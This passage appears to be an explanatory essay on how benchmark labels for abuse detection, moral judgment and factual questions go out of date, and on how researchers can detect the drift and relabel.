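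In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of splitting a dataset into training and test posts, either at random or with the latest posts reserved for testing. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100 for classifiers based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Latest posts as test |
|---|---|---|---|
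| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Italian, hate speech about minorities | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |

Performance falls more in the datasets that cover two or three years than in those that cover less than one. The Chinese dataset is an exception, and Jin and colleagues suggest this may be because it concerns a single subject. The number of years is therefore a poor guide to how much performance will fall unless the subject is also known.

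Jin and colleagues also tested a general language model that they had not trained on any of the datasets. On the English sexism and racism posts, it scored 71.5 on the latest posts and 64.3 on the random selection. The trained classifiers evidently did badly on the latest posts because they were trained on older examples, not because the latest posts were harder. This is much less of a problem for a model trained on a large part of the web.

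Justen and colleagues distinguish "real" drift, in which moderators would judge the same comment differently, from "virtual" drift, in which the comments change but the standard does not. Real drift makes a benchmark's old labels wrong. The pandemic vocabulary is mostly virtual drift, which leaves the labels correct but makes the items less like what people now write, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles current abuse.

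### How an old benchmark distorts scores

When labels are wrong because opinion has changed, the benchmark rewards models with dated views and penalises those that have kept up. Suppose each item has two possible answers, and the majority answer has reversed on a share $r$ of them since annotators labelled the items. One model matches the old majority on a share $a$ of the items. Another matches the current majority equally often. The first scores $a$ on the old benchmark. If the second makes its errors equally often on all items, it scores

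$$a(1-r)+(1-a)r=a-r(2a-1)$$

If $a$ is 95% and 5% of the answers have reversed, the dated model scores 95% and the current one 90.5%. Even a model that matched current opinion on every item would score only 95%, the same as the dated model.

The penalty grows as models improve. If 5% of answers have reversed, a model that is right 70% of the time loses two points, while one that is right 95% of the time loses 4.5. Differences between models also tend to shrink near the top of the scale, so the penalty is more likely to change their order. The smaller penalty for less accurate models may be why the effect is hard to see in the tests with dated surveys and posts, where the models made many errors unrelated to the year.

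The scoring method also affects how soon a benchmark becomes outdated. If the question about army rule in Bangladesh still had its label from 1996, a model that gave the 1996 percentages and a model that gave the 2018 percentages would both choose "very bad" and get full marks. If the score were instead 1 minus the Wasserstein distance from the 1996 answers, the first model would get 1 and the second 0.75. A benchmark that scores whole distributions detects more differences between models, but it also starts to penalise current answers sooner.

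Putting the year in the question, as MMLU does with its moral scenarios, keeps the label correct but requires models to adjust their answers to the year, which they do poorly. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, naming a year improved 20–44% of the estimates and worsened about as many. Naming the older year improved all six models' estimates on average only when opinion had shifted very strongly, and by just 0.03 to 0.05 on the distance scale. When the shift was strong but not very strong, five of the six improved, by less than 0.01 each. A model that estimates current opinion well but ignores the date will therefore lose points on a question about 2020 if opinion has since reversed.

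## How to detect an out-of-date benchmark and decide when to refresh it

Any check for outdated labels needs an estimate of the noise floor. Researchers can get one by having two new groups relabel the same items at the same time. They can then see whether the old labels differ from the new ones by clearly more than the new groups differ from each other.

### Relabelling a sample of items

A purely random sample is inefficient because most of it falls on items that hardly anyone disputes. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are contested or concern fast-moving topics such as sex, gender and drugs. A random sample of 150 would include about 15 of them. Researchers can instead relabel all 100 and add 50 random items from the other 900.

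The results then need to be weighted by each group's share of the benchmark. If 30 of the 100 contested items and one of the 50 supposedly clear items change, the raw rate is 31 in 150, or 21%. But contested items make up only 10% of the benchmark, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4.8%. This estimate is rough, because one change in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10% among the clear items.

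The new annotators need the original instructions, definitions and answer options, even if these could be better. In the study by Arhin and colleagues, changing only the rule shifted agreement with the original labels by 32 percentage points. Each new label should also combine as many judgments as the old one did. If the old labels came from single workers and the new ones from panels of five, the two new pools will agree with each other more than either agrees with the old labels, and that gap can look like drift. Researchers can avoid this by picking one answer per item at random from each new pool.

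Two pools recruited in the same way from the same service show how much labels vary by chance. For benchmarks first labelled on Mechanical Turk, the old and new labels now also come from different platforms, so it makes sense to recruit the two new pools from different services. The noise floor then includes a platform difference. Comparing one pair of platforms gives only a small sample of such differences, but it is better than assuming there are none.

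Researchers then reweight the annotator pools to the same demographic mix, as far as they know the annotators' demographics, and count how many labels differ between each pair of rounds. If the individual judgments are still available, researchers can also compare the rounds using normalized xRR, which doesn't depend on majority votes.

The direction of the changes also helps, because chance should move about as many labels from "wrong" to "acceptable" as the other way. If 25 of 30 changed labels become "acceptable", chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 3,000 times. A more lenient annotator pool could still explain the split.

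### How many items to relabel

In the hate speech experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, about 12% of majority labels changed within weeks. If $p_0$ is a known noise floor and $p_1$ the rate of change that researchers want to be able to detect, the number of items they need is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a rise from 12% to 20%,

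$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.325+0.84\times0.4}{0.08}\right)^2\approx148$$

so about 150 items are enough. Detecting a rise to only 16% would take about 560.

These figures apply only if the noise floor is already known. If researchers have to estimate it from the same two new pools, they need more items, about 330, to detect a rise to 20%. This estimate treats the two comparisons as independent, but contested items tend to change in both, so the real number is probably somewhat lower. With two pools of five annotators each, 330 items need 3,300 judgments, which is a modest amount of work compared with building most benchmarks.

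A sample of this size can show that a benchmark has aged but not which labels are wrong. To detect a fall from 62% to 50% in acceptance of one act, researchers would need about 270 people in each round. Few AI datasets have close to that many people judging each item. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, surveyed 4,289 adults for *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), and at least 1,000 people judged each of 183 words and phrases. Two surveys of that size can detect a change of about six percentage points in responses to a single term.

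### Finding the items that moved

With smaller panels, researchers can group the changed items by topic and read them. A cluster of changed items about marijuana suggests that attitudes toward it have shifted. Changed items that share a word suggest that the word's meaning has shifted, and scattered changes among badly written items suggest that those items were faulty from the start.

Educational testing has formal methods for the same problem. A test item can become easier or harder over the years for reasons unrelated to how able the students are, for example because the curriculum changed. Psychometricians call this item parameter drift. In a common model, the probability that a person answers an item correctly is

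$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the person's ability, $b$ the item's difficulty and $a$ how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker students. For moral items, $\theta$ could stand for how permissive a person is in general, and $b$ for how permissive someone must be to accept a given act. Drift in an item is then a change in its $b$.

A change in all the items looks the same as a change in the people. Engels, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning*, point out that researchers cannot separate the two from the data alone. Researchers usually assume that most items have stayed the same and treat the rest as outliers. Some methods need a set of stable items to start from, which is circular because the goal is to find the stable items.

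Using the mean change to estimate the general trend can make stable judgments look as if they had shifted. Suppose the log-odds of acceptance (the logarithm of the ratio of people who accept an act to people who don't) rise by 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3 for five acts. The mean rise is 0.3, so after subtracting it, people would seem to have turned against the first four acts. Subtracting the median rise of 0.1 instead leaves those four nearly unchanged and shows a large shift only in the fifth.

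Engels and colleagues compared five approaches in simulations. When the drift ran mainly in one direction, the two methods that assume no item has drifted recovered the trend worst. A method that shrinks small apparent drifts to zero did best, followed by "robust linking", which gives outlying items less weight, much as the median does here. This is relevant because moral change on a topic such as drugs often runs in one direction. But these methods only detect items that moved relative to the others. If the public became slightly stricter about everything, no item would stand out, and the labels of the most evenly split items would still be wrong.

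Testing organisations also have rules for acting on drift. *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations* (Seo, 2017) describes a practice in which examiners adjust an item if it drifts the same way in two successive item pools, and remove it at once if the change is large. Waiting for a second result avoids reacting to noise.

Monitoring can also be continuous. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) simulated a test taken by between 1,001 and 3,000 people at each date, using software to look for items whose answers had changed because some test-takers had seen them in advance. The pool began with 500 items, and new ones replaced those flagged. The median number flagged at a time was always below three, few enough for people to review. A moral benchmark has no comparable stream of new human answers, so its maintainers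 would have to pay for one.

### Scoring the models again

Outdated labels do the most harm when they change which model appears better. The last step of a check is therefore to score the same models on the old and new labels and compare the rankings.

In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) re-examined FreshStack, a benchmark that tests how well search systems find technical documentation. They replaced its document collection from October 2024 with one from October 2025 and judged the documents' relevance again. All but one of the questions could still be answered, and the systems ranked in nearly the same order, with a Kendall correlation of up to 0.978. This correlation is the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so at 0.978 about 1% of pairs had swapped.

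The result doesn't carry over to moral judgments. Changes to software documents can affect all search systems about equally, while a reversal of opinion favours models whose answers fit the new majority. Still, stable rankings would be a good reason to postpone a full refresh of a moral benchmark for people who use it only to compare the models tested. Anyone who relies on the scores themselves, for instance to claim that a model matches public opinion 95% of the time, needs current labels even if the ranking is unchanged.

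### How long before a label reverses

If a share $m$ of people give the majority answer and that share falls by $r$ percentage points per year, the label reverses after

$$t=\frac{m-50}{r}$$

years. A 62% majority that falls by 1.5 points a year reverses in eight years. A 95% majority that falls just as fast lasts for 30. High-consensus items therefore outlast contested ones even when opinion on both moves at the same speed.

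Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have majorities spread evenly between 50% and 60%, and each majority shrinks by one point per year. About ten labels, or 1% of the benchmark, then reverse every year, and after five years 5% of the labels are wrong. A model that matches current opinion 95% of the time loses 0.9 points for every 1% of labels that reverse, assuming it is equally likely to make an error on any item. If it leads a more dated rival by two points, the lead disappears in a little over two years.

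The 900 uncontested items may not need relabelling for decades, so relabelling all 1,000 on the same schedule wastes money. A panel of five for every item takes 5,000 judgments, which is enough for 50 judgments on each of the 100 contested items. Larger panels help because a label from five people becomes unreliable well before the majority view changes. When 55% of people hold a view, a random panel of five returns the minority answer 41% of the time.

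The rate of change is harder to know than the current split. Gallup's figures for American moral attitudes give quite different lifetimes depending on the period:

| Behaviour | Share calling it acceptable, 2026 | Time to 50% at the long-run rate | Time to 50% at the rate since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 57% | 27 years | 3 years |
| The death penalty | 52% | 5 years | 6 years |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 58% | Moving away from 50% | 6 years |
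| Gay or lesbian relations | 62% | Moving away from 50% | 18 years |

The long-run rates start between 2001 and 2003. The rates since 2020 are less certain, with a margin of about one point per year. (Some people give no opinion, so the more common answer actually changes a little below 50%.)

If opinion is shifting by an estimated 1.5 points per year, with a margin of one point, a 62% majority could last from about five to 24 years. Planning for the faster rate is safer. A check after five years wastes little effort if the label is still sound, whereas a label that reversed in the fifth year and stayed in use until the eighth would mislead people for three years. An occasional spot check is enough for an item on extramarital affairs, where opinion is lopsided and has barely moved.

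### How often other institutions update their standards

Psychological test publishers, film classifiers and broadcasting regulators depend on public responses that can go out of date. Their schedules for refreshing these responses range from about five years to more than 20.

Psychologists interpret a person's test score by comparing it with "norms", the scores of a reference group. The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations rates the age of norms in its *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of Psychological and Educational Tests* (2025), but also reports "a lack of consensus" about how long they stay valid.

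| Institution | What people must renew | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| EFPA | Test norms | "Excellent" under 10 years, "inadequate" from 20 |
| German test reviewers | Evidence that norms are still suitable | 8 years |
| COTAN, the Dutch test-review system | Test norms | Warning after 15 years, unusable after 20 |
| Spanish test reviewers | Test norms | Unacceptable from 25 years |
| British Board of Film Classification | Guidelines for age ratings | 4 to 5 years |
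| Ofcom | Research on offensive language | 5 to 6 years |

EFPA dates norms from the year in which researchers collected most of the data, so publishing old data late doesn't make the norms count as newer. If a publisher doesn't say when it collected the data, the norms get the lowest mark. Publishers can also show that old norms still fit instead of replacing them. Reviewers may adjust for circumstances, and might expect a heavily used test with a small reference group to be revised sooner than an old test for which years of studies have found little change.

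Other guidance lists events that should prompt a revision without setting a date. *When should a test be updated or revised* (2021), from the American test publisher PAR, cites professional standards under which a test needs revision when new research, changes in its subject matter or new conditions of use make it less suitable. Even after a revision, users might not switch promptly. Maglione, Rodin and Kjer, who work for the publisher Pearson, say the company makes no recommendation about when to move to a new edition and refers users to their professional associations.

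The film and broadcasting schedules are closer to what a moral benchmark needs, because they concern judgments about what is acceptable. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) consulted more than 10,000 people for its 2014 guidelines (Prosser, 2014, *British Board of Film Classification Publishes New Classification Guidelines*). It did similar research in 2019 and spoke to 12,000 people in 2023. The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* reports that people had become more relaxed about cannabis and solvent misuse since 2019 and more concerned about violence. They wanted more caution about sex scenes in films for 12-year-olds but accepted more leniency about some sexual references near the 18 rating. A single measure of tolerance for sexual content could have missed both shifts because they went in opposite directions.

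Ofcom's research has a longer history, with studies in 2005, 2010, 2016 (Ipsos' *Attitudes to potentially offensive language on TV and radio*), 2021 and 2026. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio revealed* (2021) found that people had become more relaxed about most swearing but more concerned about discriminatory language. Ofcom described the 2026 results as "broadly consistent" with those of 2021.

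The labels in ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101 would count as excellent until about 2030 on EFPA's scale, but would already have been due for replacement on the BBFC's schedule. These schedules reflect cost and the consequences of a wrong standard, rather than measurements of how long judgments last, and the Dutch rule is explicitly a compromise between what is desirable and what is feasible. Still, Ofcom's latest results suggest that a five-year interval is short enough to catch gradual change in attitudes to language.

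### Factual benchmarks, where answers can be looked up

Factual benchmarks are much easier to check than benchmarks of moral and social judgment. One benchmark from 2023 still lists China as the most populous country, and anyone can look up that the answer is now India.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, automated such checks for five popular question sets. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a factual answer that can change. Software then searched the web for current answers on July 18 and 19, 2025, and compared them with the benchmarks' own. Multiplying the share of time-sensitive questions by the share of those that were outdated gives the share of the whole benchmark:

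| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated, of those | Outdated, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The 63.8% figure for outdated labels among the time-sensitive questions in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is almost certainly too high. GPT-4o-mini, one of the tested models, matched the web answer on 77.8% of these time-sensitive questions. If 63.8% of their labels were outdated, the model would have been right but marked wrong on at least 41.6% of them, whereas Jiang and colleagues report 17.1%. The model's results imply that at most about 39% of those labels were outdated, or 5.4% of the benchmark.

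The other figures may be somewhat too high as well. Human reviewers found 89.5% of the retrieved answers accurate, so some of the apparent ageing comes from search errors. The researchers also did not check how many answers were already wrong when the benchmarks came out. Still, the share of outdated answers depends more on subject than on age. TriviaQA is the oldest of the five benchmarks but has aged least overall, because few of its questions have answers that can change.

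The only way to find out whether people currently consider a habit rude is to ask them, so the makers of moral benchmarks may want cheaper ways to judge when a new survey is worthwhile.

### Cheaper signals

Linking items to survey questions is the most direct of these. If a benchmark includes an item about smoking weed, its maintainers can follow a national survey question on marijuana and relabel the item when the survey results shift by, say, ten points. The threshold should be larger than the survey's margin of error. When the benchmark consists of survey questions, a new survey round can supply new labels directly. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is built from the International Social Survey Programme, using one survey year for each of ten topics. Its answers on family and gender roles date from 2012 and those on health from 2021. The researchers acknowledge that such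 static data cannot track longer-term drift in attitudes. The main weakness of linking is that most everyday norms have no matching survey question.

Monitoring word meanings covers more items but detects only one kind of drift. Researchers can use the same kind of word embeddings that Xie and colleagues applied to historical texts to compare how people use a benchmark's words from year to year, and flag items whose words have shifted. This might catch a word that has become an insult, such as "gammon", but it would miss a change of opinion about gambling, because the word still means the same thing. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) includes "semantic drift" and changing social conventions among its reasons for retiring a benchmark, but sets no threshold for how much change is too much.

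The easiest signal to collect is disagreement between new models and old labels, since it requires only running the models. It has some value for factual benchmarks. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong on 17–24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark. The range was 9–11% for Llama-3.2-3B, a less accurate model released later, so a model's knowledge evidently matters more than its release date.

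Using model disagreement to find outdated moral labels is circular, because the models' answers influence the labels they are later scored against. Suppose opinion has reversed on 40 of 1,000 items. A model gives the current answer on 25 of these and the old answer on 15, and it is wrong on 48 of the other 960. Its true score is 93.7%, but the old labels give it 92.7%. If researchers relabel only the 73 items where the model disagrees with the benchmark, they correct 25 labels and the score rises to 95.2%. The score was one point too low and is now 1.5 points too high, because the model's 15 outdated answers still count as correct.

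Using several models doesn't solve the problem if they have learned the same dated opinions from similar text. Researchers can still use disagreement between the models and the labels to help choose items for human relabelling, as long as they also relabel a random sample of items on which the models and the labels agree.

### Whether moral labels should follow opinion

All of these methods assume that a label ought to match what people currently think. Not everyone accepts that.

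One argument for following public opinion is that, if there are no objective moral facts, the best available measure of a model's moral judgment is how acceptable people find it. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) concedes that this conclusion follows but calls it "beside the point". It objects that researchers often collect facts about what people think and present them as facts about ethics. A second argument is that old labels are opinions too, so leaving ETHICS unchanged keeps the opinions of crowdworkers from 2020 as the standard. There is also a practical argument, since a model that advises people on etiquette or moderates their comments has to know what they now find offensive.

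But the majority can be wrong. In 1973, most Americans said that same-sex relations were always wrong, so a benchmark that followed opinion would have marked a tolerant answer as an error until most of the public changed its mind. American acceptance of gay or lesbian relations has fallen since 2022, and if it dropped below half, the label would reverse again, though people who regard equal treatment as a moral requirement would see no reason to change the right answer.

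Models might also influence the opinions used to label benchmarks. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that people regard language models as comparable to expert ethicists. If people adopt the models' views, labels based on people's opinions will partly reflect those views.

Kierans and colleagues distinguish two problems. The "moral value problem" is to predict how people in a given population $\pi$ would answer a moral question $q$, as a probability $P(j\mid q,\pi)$ for each possible judgment $j$. The "moral norm problem" is to reach a judgment by a valid argument from a stated moral theory. A model can succeed at either and fail at the other. Labels for the moral value problem need a date because a population's views change. Labels for the moral norm problem change only when someone finds a mistake in the argument or the relevant facts change.

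That separation settles part of the dispute, because many of the arguments on each side concern different uses. Predicting opinion requires current data, while judging whether a model behaves well requires a principle that its users can examine. The separation doesn't settle which theory to choose. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, while a Kantian rules out using people merely as a means, and the two will label some items differently. Kierans and colleagues also say that nobody has yet built a broad set of reliable answers for the second problem. Labels based on principles can also go out of date. Respect for an opponent was as good a principle in April 2020 as in January, but it no longer required a handshake.

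LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, go further and argue that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical. They prefer to talk about values instead of ethics, because it is then obvious that someone has to specify whose values they are. Under their proposal, researchers could still measure a system's agreement with a population but could not report the result as moral correctness.

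### Publishing dated response distributions

Benchmark makers can leave some of these choices to users by publishing the share of people who gave each answer, along with the date, the population, the number of respondents and the instructions. An item on gambling would show 71% acceptance in 2020 and 57% in 2026. The majority label alone would hide this fall, because most respondents accepted gambling in both years. With the full figures, users could score models against either year or use a stated principle instead.

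Similar recommendations exist for other kinds of data. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for predicting changes in networks, recommends that the benchmark's maintainers state the period each label covers. It also recommends that they release corrections as a new version, retest the standard models and mark earlier results as belonging to the old version. San Joaquin and colleagues want the version number next to the benchmark's name in every citation. They also recommend a report on which parts remain valid and how to read past scores.

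When Ofcom decided seven complaints about offensive language in 2022, it used its 2016 research because that was in force when the programmes aired, even though its 2021 update was available by then (*Note to Broadcasters Offensive Language Breaches*, 2022). Similarly, a model's published score can remain based on the labels in use when it was tested, while evaluators test new models on both versions of the benchmark for a while so that people can compare them with older models.

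This requires a larger panel. With five annotators, the published share can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. With 50, its standard error is about seven points, which is too large to track a single item from year to year but small enough to show a trend across a few dozen items on the same topic.
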